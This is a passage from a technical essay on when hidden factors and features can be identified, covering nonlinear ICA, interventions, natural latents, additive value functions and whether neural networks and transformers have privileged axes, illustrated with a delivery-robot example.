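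Observers can test part of the model without knowing the true factors. With ten segments and two factors, the nine log density differences between one segment and the others must all be combinations of the same two functions, and the recovered factors must be independent in every segment. Data from many segments can fail this test, which would show that the model is wrong. With a single distribution, the test would always pass, because the Darmois construction always finds independent factors.

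Passing the test is weaker evidence. If the robot's designers had built it around the total t = d + b, the method would still return b, because b, unlike t, is independent of d. The factors don't have to be fully independent, though. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, one extension allows dependence between them as long as it is the same in every segment. The dependence then cancels in the second step, as the Jacobian does.

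### Signals with their own history

A recording can also supply the extra information without being divided into segments. If two voices are independent, then one voice now is independent of the other at any delay, such as a tenth of a second ago. Each delay adds a constraint that a wrong unmixing would have to satisfy.

Liu (2025) uses this to prove a theorem in *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows*. The theorem assumes that the other signals don't help predict a missing value of one signal once the rest of that signal is known. If the signals depend on their own histories in sufficiently different ways, any smooth unmixing whose outputs have the same property recovers them, except for their order and a separate function applied to each. The proof again takes derivatives that make the Jacobian term vanish.

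Two Gaussian signals that fade at the same rate are a counterexample. If each depends on its own past in the same way after rescaling, every rotation of the pair also satisfies the assumption. An observer would have some warning, because the recovered signals would also look Gaussian and fade at the same rate.

### Restrictions on the mixing

Someone with neither labels nor a time series can instead restrict the mixing function f. One strict assumption is that f is a local isometry, meaning it preserves small distances. If there are as many observed variables as factors, this makes the problem linear, because a map whose derivative is a rotation at every point must be one fixed rotation plus a shift, a classical theorem that Buchholz and colleagues point to. With more observed variables than factors, f can bend the space of factors like a sheet of paper, but can't stretch it.

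Assuming a local isometry rules out many ordinary effects. For example, moving an object a metre further away changes the picture less if the object was already distant. But the assumption also fixes the scale of each factor, which most other assumptions leave open. One unit of a factor is the amount that changes the picture by one unit. The unit for a robot's deliveries would therefore depend on how visible the parcels are, which has little to do with how much anyone values them.

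Real mixing functions will rarely be exact isometries. Buchholz and colleagues note that a map whose derivative is close to a rotation everywhere is close to a single fixed rotation. They suggest that such results could extend the theory to approximate isometries.

A weaker assumption is the condition of perpendicular effects from Gresele and colleagues, who call their approach independent mechanism analysis. They measure departures from the condition by

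C = Σᵢ log ‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖ − log |det J_f|,

averaged over the data, where J_f is the Jacobian of f. The first term is the log volume of a box whose sides are as long as the effects of the factors. The second is the log volume of the slanted box that those effects actually span. The two are equal only if the effects are perpendicular.

Polar coordinates satisfy the condition. A small change in the radius moves a point outwards, and a small change in the angle moves it sideways, so C is zero although the mapping is nonlinear. The two brightness factors don't satisfy it. Their effects, (1, 0) and (1, 1), have lengths 1 and √2 but span an area of only 1, so C = log √2, or about 0.35.

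Gresele and colleagues proved that C is positive for every Darmois solution if at least two of the observed variables are dependent. They also trained networks to learn Darmois solutions for 1,000 random mixtures of two factors, and C was clearly above zero each time. Adding C as a penalty in training improved recovery of five and seven factors when the true mixing satisfied the assumption.

However, Buchholz and colleagues show that if the distribution of the observations stays the same under every rotation, many wrong solutions also have C = 0. They regard these cases as too special to be a general obstacle. Nobody has proved full identifiability for this class of mixing functions. At best, the factors can be recovered up to their order and a separate function applied to each one, since neither changes C.

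An observer can compute C for a learned model but not for the true mixing. The blended brightness factors that the linear VAE learns, for example, have C = 0.

Hidden factors can be recoverable when each one affects only some of the observations, which is called sparse mixing. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) assumes that for each factor there is a set of observed variables that have only that factor in common. For example, if one sensor responds to deliveries and charge and another to deliveries and temperature, deliveries are the only factor that affects both. Under further technical conditions, choosing the model with the fewest links from factors to observations then recovers the factors, up to their order and a separate function of each. For linear mixtures, a similar condition works even if all the factors are Gaussian, because rotating the true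 weights would make some of the zero weights nonzero.

If a lamp brightens every pixel, no other factor can meet this assumption, because every set of pixels has the lamp in common. An object that can appear anywhere in the picture causes the same problem, because its position can affect any pixel. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless conclude from experiments on images that their conditions may hold in several practical cases.

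Sparsity in a learned model doesn't prove that the true mixing is sparse. Whether the mixing is sparse also depends on the coordinates of the observations. Replacing pixels with sums and differences of pixels could make the mixing no longer sparse, even though the scene is the same.

### Changing one factor at a time

So far the factors have been at least nearly independent, but real factors often cause one another. For example, a robot that makes more deliveries ends its shift with less charge. Causal representation learning tries to recover both the hidden factors and the causal links between them. Its main positive results rely on interventions, experiments that change how one factor comes about and leave the rest of the process unchanged.

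If the factors are independent, one intervention on each leaves no matrix A to determine. When an intervention changes only the distribution of factor i, the subtraction in the proof above cancels everything except a function of sᵢ, so the observer gets a quantity that depends on that factor alone.

Causal links make a second intervention useful. Write the density of the robot's factors as p(d) p(b | d), where the second part describes how deliveries drain the battery. Now suppose that at the end of each shift, before the camera takes its picture, the owner swaps the battery for a random one from a shelf. This replaces p(b | d) with a distribution p′(b) that ignores deliveries. Compared with an ordinary day, the log density of the pictures changes by

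log p′(b) − log p(b | d),

which still depends on d. But if the owner uses a different shelf on other days, with charges distributed as p″(b), the difference between the two kinds of experimental day is

log p′(b) − log p″(b).

This depends on b alone. The owner can also draw the number of deliveries at random from two different lists. The battery still drains as usual, so p(b | d) cancels and leaves a function of d alone.

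The same argument works for any number of factors. Two sufficiently different interventions on each factor identify them all, provided the observer knows which pairs of experiments targeted the same factor. The mixing can be any smooth, invertible function. Again, the data don't determine the order of the factors or the separate function that may have transformed each one.

Interventions also give a reason to prefer d and b to d and t. After a battery swap, the charge no longer depends on the deliveries but the total t = d + b still does, so the swap is not an intervention on t alone. An owner who topped up the battery until d + b matched a randomly chosen target would, however, be intervening on t. The theorem assumes we know which experiments change only one factor. Someone who swaps the batteries themselves may have good grounds for that assumption, but someone who only finds data labelled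 "experiment 1" and "experiment 2" has to take it on trust.

### Latent variables that two agents must share

The theorems above compare a learned model with the process that generated the data. The pointers problem requires comparing two models, a person's and an AI's. John Wentworth and David Lorell have studied when one agent can be sure that its latent variables are functions of the other's. They call latent variables that meet their conditions "natural latents".

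Suppose Alice and Bob both predict two sets of records, X₁ and X₂. These might be the customers' receipts and the stock count at the depot. They agree on the probability of every combination of records but may explain them differently. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known;
- X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

The number of deliveries qualifies if it can be determined from either record and the records share no other information. Λ must then be a function of any latent variable M in Bob's model that also makes X₁ and X₂ conditionally independent.

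The proof is short. Alice can compute Λ as f₁(X₁) or as f₂(X₂), and the two results always agree. Once M is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Two quantities that always agree can be independent only if neither varies, so M determines Λ. If Bob's latent variable is also natural, the same argument works in reverse, and each agent can translate the other's variable. Real records contain mistakes, so the second condition will hold only approximately, but Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions that tolerate small violations.

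Alice can check both conditions in her own model without looking inside Bob's. But she can't use her model alone to check whether Bob makes the same predictions, or whether his latent variable accounts for everything the two records have in common.

The theorem guarantees that the agents share information, but they may not use the same coordinates. If both records reveal the robot's deliveries and its charge, (d, b) and (d, t) are both natural latents. Alice and Bob could translate perfectly and still disagree about whether the weight on deliveries is 3 or 2.

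### What happens with finite data

The identifiability theorems assume that the observer knows the distributions exactly. Real observers have samples and an imperfect training procedure. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists what the guarantee of Khemakhem and colleagues requires when someone applies it to a VAE:

- a model flexible enough to represent any mixing function;
- an encoder that can match the true distribution of the factors given an observation;
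- infinite data;
- training that finds the global optimum.

The method can work without all of this. Khemakhem and colleagues generated artificial data with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 points each. Their VAE, which receives the segment label, recovered factors whose average correlation with the true ones was more than 0.95. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed on the same data.

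Hyvärinen and Morioka's method, time-contrastive learning, trains a network to predict which segment an observation came from. With infinite data, the best possible classifier has to learn the log density differences in the proof, so its last hidden layer contains the values of q up to a linear map. With a finite sample, the classifier may not have to learn them. Khemakhem and colleagues constructed data in which the average of one observed variable changed so much between segments that this variable alone was enough to identify the segment. The classifier reached high accuracy without separating the factors. Their own method, which models the whole distribution of the observations, did not have this problem.

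Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, tries to calculate how much data is enough. Let ε be the error, defined as one minus the average absolute correlation between true and recovered factors. Jiang's answer is that the required number of samples grows in proportion to

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ),

where n is the number of factors, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and Δ measures how much the distribution of the factors differs between the two most similar segments. Halving the error would take four times as much data.

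This formula can't be a general guarantee, because Δ is positive even when the segments differ only in the averages of Gaussian factors. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that no amount of data recovers the factors in that case. Jiang's argument that fewer samples can never be enough also has a gap. It relies on problems that differ in the signs of the factors, but the error measure doesn't depend on signs. The formula is better read as a guess about how the number of samples needed grows in well-behaved cases.

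Jiang's simulations closely matched the predicted effects of n and Δ, but not of more data. The theory predicts that the error shrinks in proportion to the number of samples to the power −0.5. Jiang tried 15 configurations, and the first to show any improvement with more data had an exponent of −0.0014. At that rate, a thousand times as much data would reduce the error by about 1%, compared with the predicted 97%. Jiang attributes the gap to training, which stops after a limited number of steps and may not reach the optimum. If that is right, collecting more records of the robot's shifts would help little until training improved.

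## If values add up over some features, does that single the features out?

The robot's value function is additive whether we use deliveries and charge or deliveries and the total, so we can't tell which pair to use even if we know the function perfectly. Most functions are more informative because they aren't linear. Suppose an observer knows a value function V exactly at every state and looks for coordinates in which V is a sum of separate terms. If only one set of coordinates works, additivity singles out the features, and each term is one feature's contribution. Whether only one set works depends on the shape of V and on which changes of coordinates the observer allows.

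### Linear changes of coordinates

We start with linear changes, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones and the new coordinates together determine the old ones.

The function V = xy is purely an interaction between x and y. One more unit of x adds y to V, so x has no value of its own, and V is not additive in x and y. But V is additive in u = (x + y)/2 and v = (x − y)/2, because u² − v² = xy. At x = 3 and y = 1, for example, u is 2 and v is 1, so V = 4 − 1 = 3. The pair (cx + y/c)/2 and (cx − y/c)/2 works too, for any nonzero number c. With c = 2, the coordinates of the same state are 3.25 and 2.75, and the difference of their squares is again 3.

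The function x² + y² is the squared distance from the origin, which no rotation changes, so it is additive in any perpendicular pair of axes. The function x⁴ + y⁴ looks similar but isn't. If we rotate by 45 degrees, with p = (x + y)/√2 and q = (y − x)/√2, it becomes

p⁴/2 + 3p²q² + q⁴/2,

and the middle term depends on both coordinates.

A linear term causes a different problem. Let V = x² + y, and let t = y + 3x. Then V = (x² − 3x) + t, which is additive in x and t. When x is positive, increasing it always raises V in the first description, but in the second it lowers V until x reaches 1.5. As with the robot, the descriptions differ because the first holds y fixed while x changes and the second holds t fixed.

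| V | Linear coordinates in which V is additive |
|---|---|
| 3x + y | all of them |
| xy | infinitely many pairs, but not x and y |
| x² + y² | infinitely many, including every perpendicular pair |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | only x and y |
| x⁴ + y | x, with y plus any multiple of x |

The table ignores reordering and changes of unit.

### Why curvature fixes the axes

The mixed second derivative ∂²V/∂x∂y measures how much the effect of x changes as y changes. If V is a sum of a function of x and a function of y, this derivative is zero everywhere. Conversely, if the derivative is zero everywhere, the slope of V in x does not depend on y, so V must be such a sum. In *Factorizing Multivariate Function Classes*, Lin proves that for any number of coordinates, V is additive if and only if its Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, is diagonal at every state.

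Now suppose V = f₁(s₁) + … + fₙ(sₙ) and V is also additive in other coordinates t, where s = Bt for some invertible matrix B. In the new coordinates the Hessian H becomes BᵀHB. Its off-diagonal entries must be zero, so for any two different new coordinates j and k,

Σᵢ Bᵢⱼ Bᵢₖ fᵢ″(sᵢ) = 0

at every state. If only s₁ changes, only the first term of this sum can change, but the sum must stay at zero. So the first term is constant, and the same goes for every other term. What follows depends on the shape of fᵢ:

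- If the second derivative of fᵢ varies, the term can be constant only if BᵢⱼBᵢₖ = 0 for every pair j and k. Row i of B then has a single nonzero entry, which means that sᵢ is a multiple of one new coordinate.
- If fᵢ is quadratic, its term is constant whatever B is. The terms of two quadratic components can therefore cancel each other, as they do when we rotate x² + y². A lone quadratic component has nothing to cancel against, so its row also has a single nonzero entry.
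- If fᵢ is linear, its second derivative is zero and the equation doesn't restrict row i at all. This is how y could become t − 3x.

So if no component is linear and at most one is quadratic, every row of B has a single nonzero entry. Because B is invertible, these entries are in different columns, so the new coordinates are the old ones, reordered and rescaled.

The proof for linear ICA uses the same argument, with the log density in place of V. The one Gaussian factor that ICA permits corresponds to the one permitted quadratic component. Linear components have no counterpart in ICA, because a density whose logarithm is a straight line would grow without bound in one direction and could not integrate to one.

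The two methods can give different features for the same robot. Suppose deliveries d and charge b are independent and not Gaussian, but V = d⁴ + (d + b)⁴. ICA then recovers d and b from the records, while V is additive only in d and the total, d + b. Both answers are correct, because ICA describes how the robot's states come about and additivity describes how the network scores them. The same set of features need not serve both purposes.

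### Finding the axes

The argument also gives a method. Suppose an observer has the formula

V = 3x²y − 3xy² + y³,

which doesn't look like a sum of two separate terms. At x = 1, y = 2, its Hessian H₁ has rows (12, −6) and (−6, 6). At x = 2, y = 3, its Hessian H₂ has rows (18, −6) and (−6, 6). If V is additive in some coordinates, both matrices are diagonal there. In that case the steps along the new axes are eigenvectors of H₁⁻¹H₂, meaning directions that this matrix only stretches.

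H₁⁻¹H₂ has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). It doubles the step (1, 1) and leaves the step (0, 1) unchanged. The step (1, 1) raises x and y equally, so it leaves y − x fixed, and the step (0, 1) leaves x fixed. The features must therefore be x and y − x, which matches V = x³ + (y − x)³. The factors 2 and 1 are the ratios of each term's curvatures at the two states.

If both terms were quadratic, both ratios would be 1 at any pair of states, and every direction would be an eigenvector. If one term were linear, H₁ would have no inverse.

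Lin notes that the method generally needs Hessians at two points, although one is enough if the only possible changes are rotations and reflections. To test the method, Lin mixed two natural sound recordings and estimated the second derivatives of the log density from a histogram of 32,000 points. The two most common solutions were 0.008 and 0.013 radians away from the true directions, both less than one degree.

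However, finding axes this way doesn't show that V is additive. If the Hessian at one of the two states is positive definite (V curves upwards in every direction there), some coordinates will make both Hessians diagonal whatever V is like elsewhere. The observer has to check that the same axes also make the Hessian diagonal at other states.

### Yuan's theorem

Statisticians study the same question in regression, where they call a sum of curved functions of weighted sums an additive index model:

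V(x) = μ + h₁(w₁ᵀx) + … + hₖ(wₖᵀx).

Each vector wᵢ is a direction, and each hᵢ is a ridge function, so called because its graph runs unchanged at right angles to wᵢ. Yuan (2011), in *On the Identifiability of Additive Index Models*, answered an open question about when the data determine the directions and functions in such a model. The full theorem, as Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019), in *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints*, restate it, has three conditions:

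- no direction is a weighted sum of the others;
- at most one ridge function is linear, and its direction is perpendicular to all the others;
- at most one ridge function is quadratic.

Conventions remove the few trivial ambiguities that remain. In *Generalised additive and index models with shape constraints*, Chen and Samworth (2018) require every ridge function to equal zero at zero, which moves all constants into μ, and scale each direction so that the absolute values of its entries sum to one. If a function's assumed shape would allow its direction to be flipped, they also require the direction's first nonzero entry to be positive.

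Yuan proves that if several of the functions are quadratic, the non-quadratic ones and their directions are still identifiable. In x⁴ + y² + z², for example, an observer can identify the x direction. The y and z directions are not identifiable, because y² + z² is a squared distance and any perpendicular pair of axes in the same plane describes it equally well. A table of what a network values could therefore have some rows that the value function determines and others that it doesn't.

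The condition on the linear term is less harmless than the conventions about constants and signs, because being perpendicular depends on the starting coordinates. Two people can both follow the rule and report different sums for the same function. Someone who receives x and y as inputs will report x² + y. Someone who receives x and t = y + 3x will consider t perpendicular to x and report (x² − 3x) + t.

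Yang and colleagues require all the directions to be perpendicular, and prove that several of the functions can then be quadratic if their coefficients differ. By this rule, x² + 2y² has only one pair of axes. But if we measure y in smaller units, so that Y = √2·y, the function becomes x² + Y², which has infinitely many. So the different coefficients identify the axes only if we already know the right units for comparing x with y.

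Other restrictions remove the quadratic exception without any such choice. Ju, Park and Tarpey (2024), in *Projection-pursuit Bayesian regression for symmetric matrix predictors*, predict cognitive test scores from a symmetric matrix M, which records how strongly each pair of brain regions is connected. Their features all have the form γᵀMγ for some vector γ. Rotating two quadratic terms would replace their features with blends of the two, which no longer have this form, so having several quadratic terms does not stop the features from being singled out.

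A sum with linear terms can still be written using different features. Suppose two features have vectors γ₁ = (1, 0) and γ₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and each has a weight of 1. Their sum equals a weighted sum of two other features of the same form, whose vectors are perpendicular and whose weights are 1.6 and 0.4. The same function can therefore be described with two features that matter equally or with two features of which one matters four times as much as the other.

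### More features than dimensions

Yang and colleagues point out that if all the ridge functions are the same fixed activation function, an additive index model is a neural network with one hidden layer. Yuan's theorem does not identify the neurons in many such networks, because its first condition limits the number of terms to the number of inputs, and many hidden layers have more neurons than that.

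Even a sum of fourth powers can fail to single out its features when there are more features than dimensions. Take three directions in the plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and let V be the sum of the fourth powers of the state's coordinates along them. At the point (1, 0), V is 1 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 1.125. Directions at 30, 90 and 150 degrees give 9/16 + 0 + 9/16, which is also 1.125. The two sums agree at every point (x, y), because both equal (9/8)(x² + y²)². Rotating all three directions together by any angle leaves V unchanged.

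### Rescaling one coordinate at a time

If V is additive in x and y, it remains additive when we replace x by any one-to-one function of x, such as its cube. Rescaling each coordinate separately in this way never mixes them, but it can change every weight and the shape of every curve.

For example, suppose a robot's value is √d + b, where d is the number of deliveries and b is its charge. The first term flattens as d grows, so each further delivery seems to matter less. If the network instead represents D = √d, the value is D + b, which rises in a straight line with D. Claims about diminishing returns therefore depend on the scale of the feature, but the effect of a particular change does not. If the robot goes from 4 to 9 deliveries with the same charge, D goes from 2 to 3, and the value rises by 1 in both descriptions.

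Rescaling V itself can also create or destroy additivity. For positive x and y, the product xy is not additive in x and y, but its logarithm is, because log(xy) = log x + log y. Both rank all states in the same order, so an observer who knows only the ranking can't tell whether x and y interact.

The uniqueness result fails if we allow features to be rescaled separately as well as combined linearly. If every term of V is strictly increasing, we can use the terms as coordinates. For x³ + y³, let X = x³ and Y = y³. Then V = X + Y, which is linear and so additive in every basis. The theorem singles out x and y only if the observer has already decided to combine x and y linearly, rather than their cubes.

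### Smooth changes of coordinates

If the observer allows any smooth change of coordinates, additivity is uninformative almost everywhere. Suppose V has a nonzero slope in x at some state. Then, by the inverse function theorem, V and y together determine x near that state, so they are valid coordinates there. In these coordinates the value function is additive, with a weight of 1 on V and 0 on y.

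The weight on y needn't be 0. For any number c, let X = V − cy. Then V = X + cy, and X and y are also valid coordinates near that state. If V = xy and the state is (3, 1), choosing c = 5 gives X = −2 and V = −2 + 5, while choosing c = −5 gives X = 8 and V = 8 − 5. The feature y is the same in both cases, but the observer can give it any weight by redefining the other feature.

This construction fails where the slope of V is zero in every direction, but even at an ordinary peak, trough or saddle, the fact that values add up doesn't single out the features. By the Morse lemma, there are smooth coordinates near such a point in which V is a constant plus a sum of squares, each with a plus or minus sign.

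This trick lets an observer split any value function into separate values, much as the Darmois construction produces independent factors from any data. Finding coordinates in which V is additive is therefore informative only if the observer limited the possible coordinates beforehand. Allowing only linear changes makes sense for a network whose next layer takes weighted sums of the features, but that reason comes from the network, not the value function.

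### A test without derivatives

An observer who has settled on coordinates can check additivity with four evaluations of V. Choose two values of the first coordinate, a and a′, and two of the second, b and b′, and compute

V(a, b) + V(a′, b′) − V(a, b′) − V(a′, b).

If V is additive, the terms cancel and the result is zero. For xy, the result is (a − a′)(b − b′), which is zero only if at least one coordinate didn't change.

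Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, proves the converse for any number of coordinates, using a version that swaps one coordinate between two states and leaves all the others in place. If the result is zero for every pair of states and every coordinate, V is additive. For two coordinates the proof is a single step. Fix a reference state (a₀, b₀), and the test gives

V(a, b) = V(a, b₀) + V(a₀, b) − V(a₀, b₀),

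where no term depends on both a and b.

Many networks need the four-point test because they use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers by zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and a test based on them would classify every such network as additive in every basis. For example, |x| + |y| is additive in x and y. In coordinates p and q, rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes √2 times the larger of |p| and |q|. Its second derivatives are still zero wherever they exist, but with the values 0 and 1 for both p and q, the four-point test gives −√2.

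The proof requires every combination of coordinate values to be possible. Di Cecco's main data set describes districts in California, with latitude and longitude among the features. Swapping the longitudes of San Diego and Eureka puts one point in the Pacific and the other in Nevada. The network returns a number for both, but nothing in its training makes those numbers likely to be sensible. A nonzero result may therefore reflect the network's behaviour at impossible combinations.

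### How additive are trained networks?

Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026), in *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, used the four-point test on networks that had learned a known function of ten inputs:

10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅.

The last five inputs have no effect, and only x₁ and x₂ interact. For each pair of inputs, the researchers averaged the absolute result of the test over many states. In an ordinary network, the pair x₁ and x₂ accounted for 31.0% of the total. In a network with units that multiply their inputs, it accounted for 60.7%, and the typical prediction error was less than half as large. The true pair still stood out in the ordinary network, since the other 44 pairs averaged less than 2% each. But most of the interaction measured in that network was absent from the function it had learned to imitate.

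Di Cecco tried to remove interactions during training by adding the average squared result of the test to the training loss as a penalty. The networks predicted house prices from eight features of a district. A mild penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction, while the squared prediction error rose only from 0.370 to 0.378. A penalty 100 times stronger removed more than 99.8%, and the error rose to 0.423.

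So two networks can be almost equally accurate and yet differ greatly in how well a table of separate values describes them. Strong interactions in a trained network may be an accident of training and not something the task requires. Part of the interaction was necessary, however. Among larger networks, the best exactly additive one had an error of 0.376 and an unrestricted one had an error of 0.282. Di Cecco attributes most of this gap to latitude and longitude, whose joint effect on prices is not the sum of their separate effects. On a small wine data set, by contrast, a moderate penalty made the networks both more additive and more accurate in all ten training runs. These are small networks and tabular data, so the figures may not carry over to large models.

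The experiments also show what goes wrong when one plots values without checking additivity. A common way to show a feature's effect is to draw a curve as that feature varies, with the others held at their averages. For median income and the age of the houses, these curves hardly changed with the strength of the penalty. The curves for latitude and longitude changed shape and settled only once most of the interaction was gone. Until then, holding the other features at different values would have given different curves. Di Cecco suggests drawing several curves for each feature, each with the others held at different values, and checking whether they coincide.

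The curves were much more reliable in exactly additive models. Four procedures for fitting such models, including one based on decision trees, produced closely matching curves for the same feature. But all four used the same coordinates, so their agreement doesn't show that latitude and longitude are the right features.

### Many additive outputs

A value function has a single output, while an image-generating network has thousands. If all of those outputs are additive in the same features, far fewer changes of coordinates remain possible.

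In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) study decoders that compute a picture as a sum of simpler pictures, such as one for each object. Each depends on its own block of latent factors, such as the object's horizontal and vertical position. They prove that if the true process has this form and is sufficiently nonlinear, any additive decoder that reconstructs the training pictures perfectly recovers the blocks, though not their order or the coordinates within each block. Unlike ICA, the theorem does not require independent factors.

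The case of two single factors shows why many outputs help. Let v₁ and v₂ be the true factors, written as smooth functions of the learned factors z₁ and z₂. The brightness of pixel k is fₖ(v₁) + gₖ(v₂), and it must also be additive in z₁ and z₂. Its mixed derivative is therefore zero:

fₖ′ · ∂₁₂v₁ + fₖ″ · ∂₁v₁∂₂v₁ + gₖ′ · ∂₁₂v₂ + gₖ″ · ∂₁v₂∂₂v₂ = 0.

Here ∂₁ and ∂₂ are derivatives in z₁ and z₂, and ∂₁₂ is the mixed derivative. The equation has four unknown quantities, ∂₁₂v₁, ∂₁v₁∂₂v₁, ∂₁₂v₂ and ∂₁v₂∂₂v₂, which are the same for every pixel, while the coefficients differ. A single output, such as a value, gives one equation, which many entangled coordinates satisfy. Four pixels with sufficiently different curves give four independent equations, so all four unknowns must be zero. Since ∂₁v₁∂₂v₁ and ∂₁v₂∂₂v₂ are both zero, each true factor varies with only one of the learned factors at each point.

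In general, a block of m factors requires m + m(m + 1)/2 outputs. Two objects that move in a plane require 10, and a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288. Having enough outputs is not sufficient, because if the decoder is linear, all its second derivatives are zero and any linear mixture of the factors works equally well.

Lachapelle and colleagues add two assumptions to conclude that each true factor corresponds to the same learned factor everywhere. The training examples must form a connected region, because otherwise the factors could swap roles from one part to another. Different settings of a block must also always produce different simpler pictures.

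The experiments tested the theory on pictures of two coloured balls, with ten training runs for each kind of decoder. Each run was scored out of 100 for how well the learned factors matched the true positions.

| Pictures | Additive decoder | Ordinary decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Balls move vertically, never both in the upper half | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Balls move in the plane, positions independent | 92.2 | 53.9 |
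| Balls move in the plane, positions dependent | 99.9 | 78.1 |

Both kinds of decoder reconstructed the pictures well, so good reconstruction alone did not show which one had separated the balls. In the first experiment, the additive decoder could also draw both balls in the upper half, a combination absent from its training data, by adding the two simpler pictures.

For the second and third data sets, the researchers removed every picture in which one ball hid part of the other. When one object covers another, the picture isn't the sum of two separate pictures, so additivity fails in many ordinary scenes. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) goes beyond additive functions and characterises functions whose interactions are limited to a given order.

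A network that scores states for many different goals might resemble these decoders. If every score were a sum of curves, one for each of the same few features, and the curves differed enough from goal to goal, the scores together could rule out smooth changes of coordinates that no single score rules out. If each score were a weighted sum of the features, adding goals would not help single out the features.

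## Does a trained network have axes of its own?

We can't determine from the value function 3d + b whether to describe the delivery robot by its deliveries d and charge b or by another pair of variables, but we might be able to from the network that computes the function. The network stores its representation as a list of numbers. If its later layers treat the entries of that list differently from mixtures of them, the entries form a set of axes that no observer chose. To check this, we can ask which changes of coordinates the weights can absorb, meaning that we can adjust the weights to cancel the change and keep every output the same.

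### Linear layers and ReLU neurons

When one linear layer feeds directly into another, multiplying the first layer's output by a rotation or any other invertible matrix need not change the network's output, because the second layer's weights can undo it. A linear readout of a score can undo it in the same way.

A ReLU between the layers removes most of this freedom. Suppose the first layer's output is h = (1, −1), which the ReLU turns into (1, 0). If we first rotate h by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

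Let A be an invertible matrix that we apply before the ReLU, and let B be the matrix that the next layer must then undo. For the change to work, we need ReLU(Ah) = B·ReLU(h) for every h.

1. Entry i on the left is the ReLU of a weighted sum of the entries of h, so its graph has a kink wherever that sum is zero. The right side can only have a kink where a single entry of h is zero. So the sum contains just one entry, and row i of A has one nonzero number.
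2. If that number were negative, the left side would grow as the entry of h became more negative. The right side ignores negative entries, so the number must be positive.

The weights can therefore absorb only a reordering of the neurons and a positive rescaling of each. For example, we can double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weight without changing the output. If an output adds up two neurons with weights of 3 and 1, rescaling the neurons could change those weights to 1.5 and 40, but it can't make either weight negative or zero. The product of a neuron's outgoing weight and its typical activation stays the same. In practice, the weights can also absorb some mixtures of neurons that are above zero on every input, because those neurons behave like linear units.

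In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested whether retraining could undo a rotation in a nonlinear network. They took a network that classified small photographs with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation to the inputs of one layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained the layers after it. They then repeated this with each later layer in turn. Accuracy fell about as much as when they replaced the frozen layers with untrained random ones.

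The neurons' axes therefore matter, but separate runs put different features on them. Brown and colleagues paired the neurons of two trained networks as well as possible and found that the correlation between partners hardly changed as they made the networks wider. Except at the narrowest widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. The match improved considerably when the second network started with the first one's early layers and kept them frozen. In some architectures, sharing two blocks of layers was enough for this improvement.

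### One rotation for a whole transformer

Current language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds an update to it. After the last layer, a linear readout turns the vector into a score for each possible next token, or into a single score in a reward model.

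Before a layer reads the vector x, many transformers apply RMSNorm, which divides x by ‖x‖/√n, where n is the number of coordinates. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, follow earlier work on model compression in showing that the weights can then absorb a rotation R of the whole stream:

1. Rotate the vector that each token starts with, so that x becomes Rx.
2. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so RMSNorm(Rx) = R·RMSNorm(x).
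3. Replace every matrix W that reads from the stream by WRᵀ. Since RᵀR is the identity, each layer receives the same numbers as before.
4. Replace every matrix W that writes to the stream by RW. Each layer then adds Ru instead of u, and the new vector is Rx + Ru = R(x + u).
5. Replace the final readout W by WRᵀ.

Each layer adds its update to the old vector, so all layers must use the same matrix R. R can't stretch some directions more than others, because that would change the lengths that RMSNorm divides by.

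RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. The gains would single out the coordinates, but a matrix multiplication comes next, so we can fold them into that matrix before rotating. An older normalization, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction. In a small transformer with random weights, Gong and colleagues found that a shared rotation still changed the predictions very little under LayerNorm, while giving each matrix a different rotation changed them much more.

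A stream with 768 coordinates, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, can be rotated in 294,528 independent ways. If the readout of a value puts weights of 3 and 1 on two coordinates, a rotation can change them to 3.16 and 0, or 2.24 and 2.24. So we can't tell from the network's behaviour whether the value depends on one coordinate of the stream or on hundreds.

| Where the representation is | Changes the weights can absorb | What remains of the weights 3 and 1 |
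|---|---|---|
| Between two linear layers | any invertible matrix | they are not both zero |
| ReLU neurons | reordering and positive rescaling | both are positive |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | one shared rotation or reflection | their length, √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16 |

Many transformer layers also contain hidden neurons that each apply a nonlinearity. Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect their activations, because their inputs stay the same. A claim that a single "value neuron" tracks reward is therefore easier to defend for a hidden neuron than for a coordinate of the residual stream.

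### Why training can still prefer some axes

Even if the architecture treats all directions of the stream alike, the training procedure may not. Plain gradient descent does treat them alike, because if we rotate the starting weights, every gradient rotates with them and the whole run is a rotated copy of the original. Random starting weights usually favour no direction, so on average the trained weights don't either.

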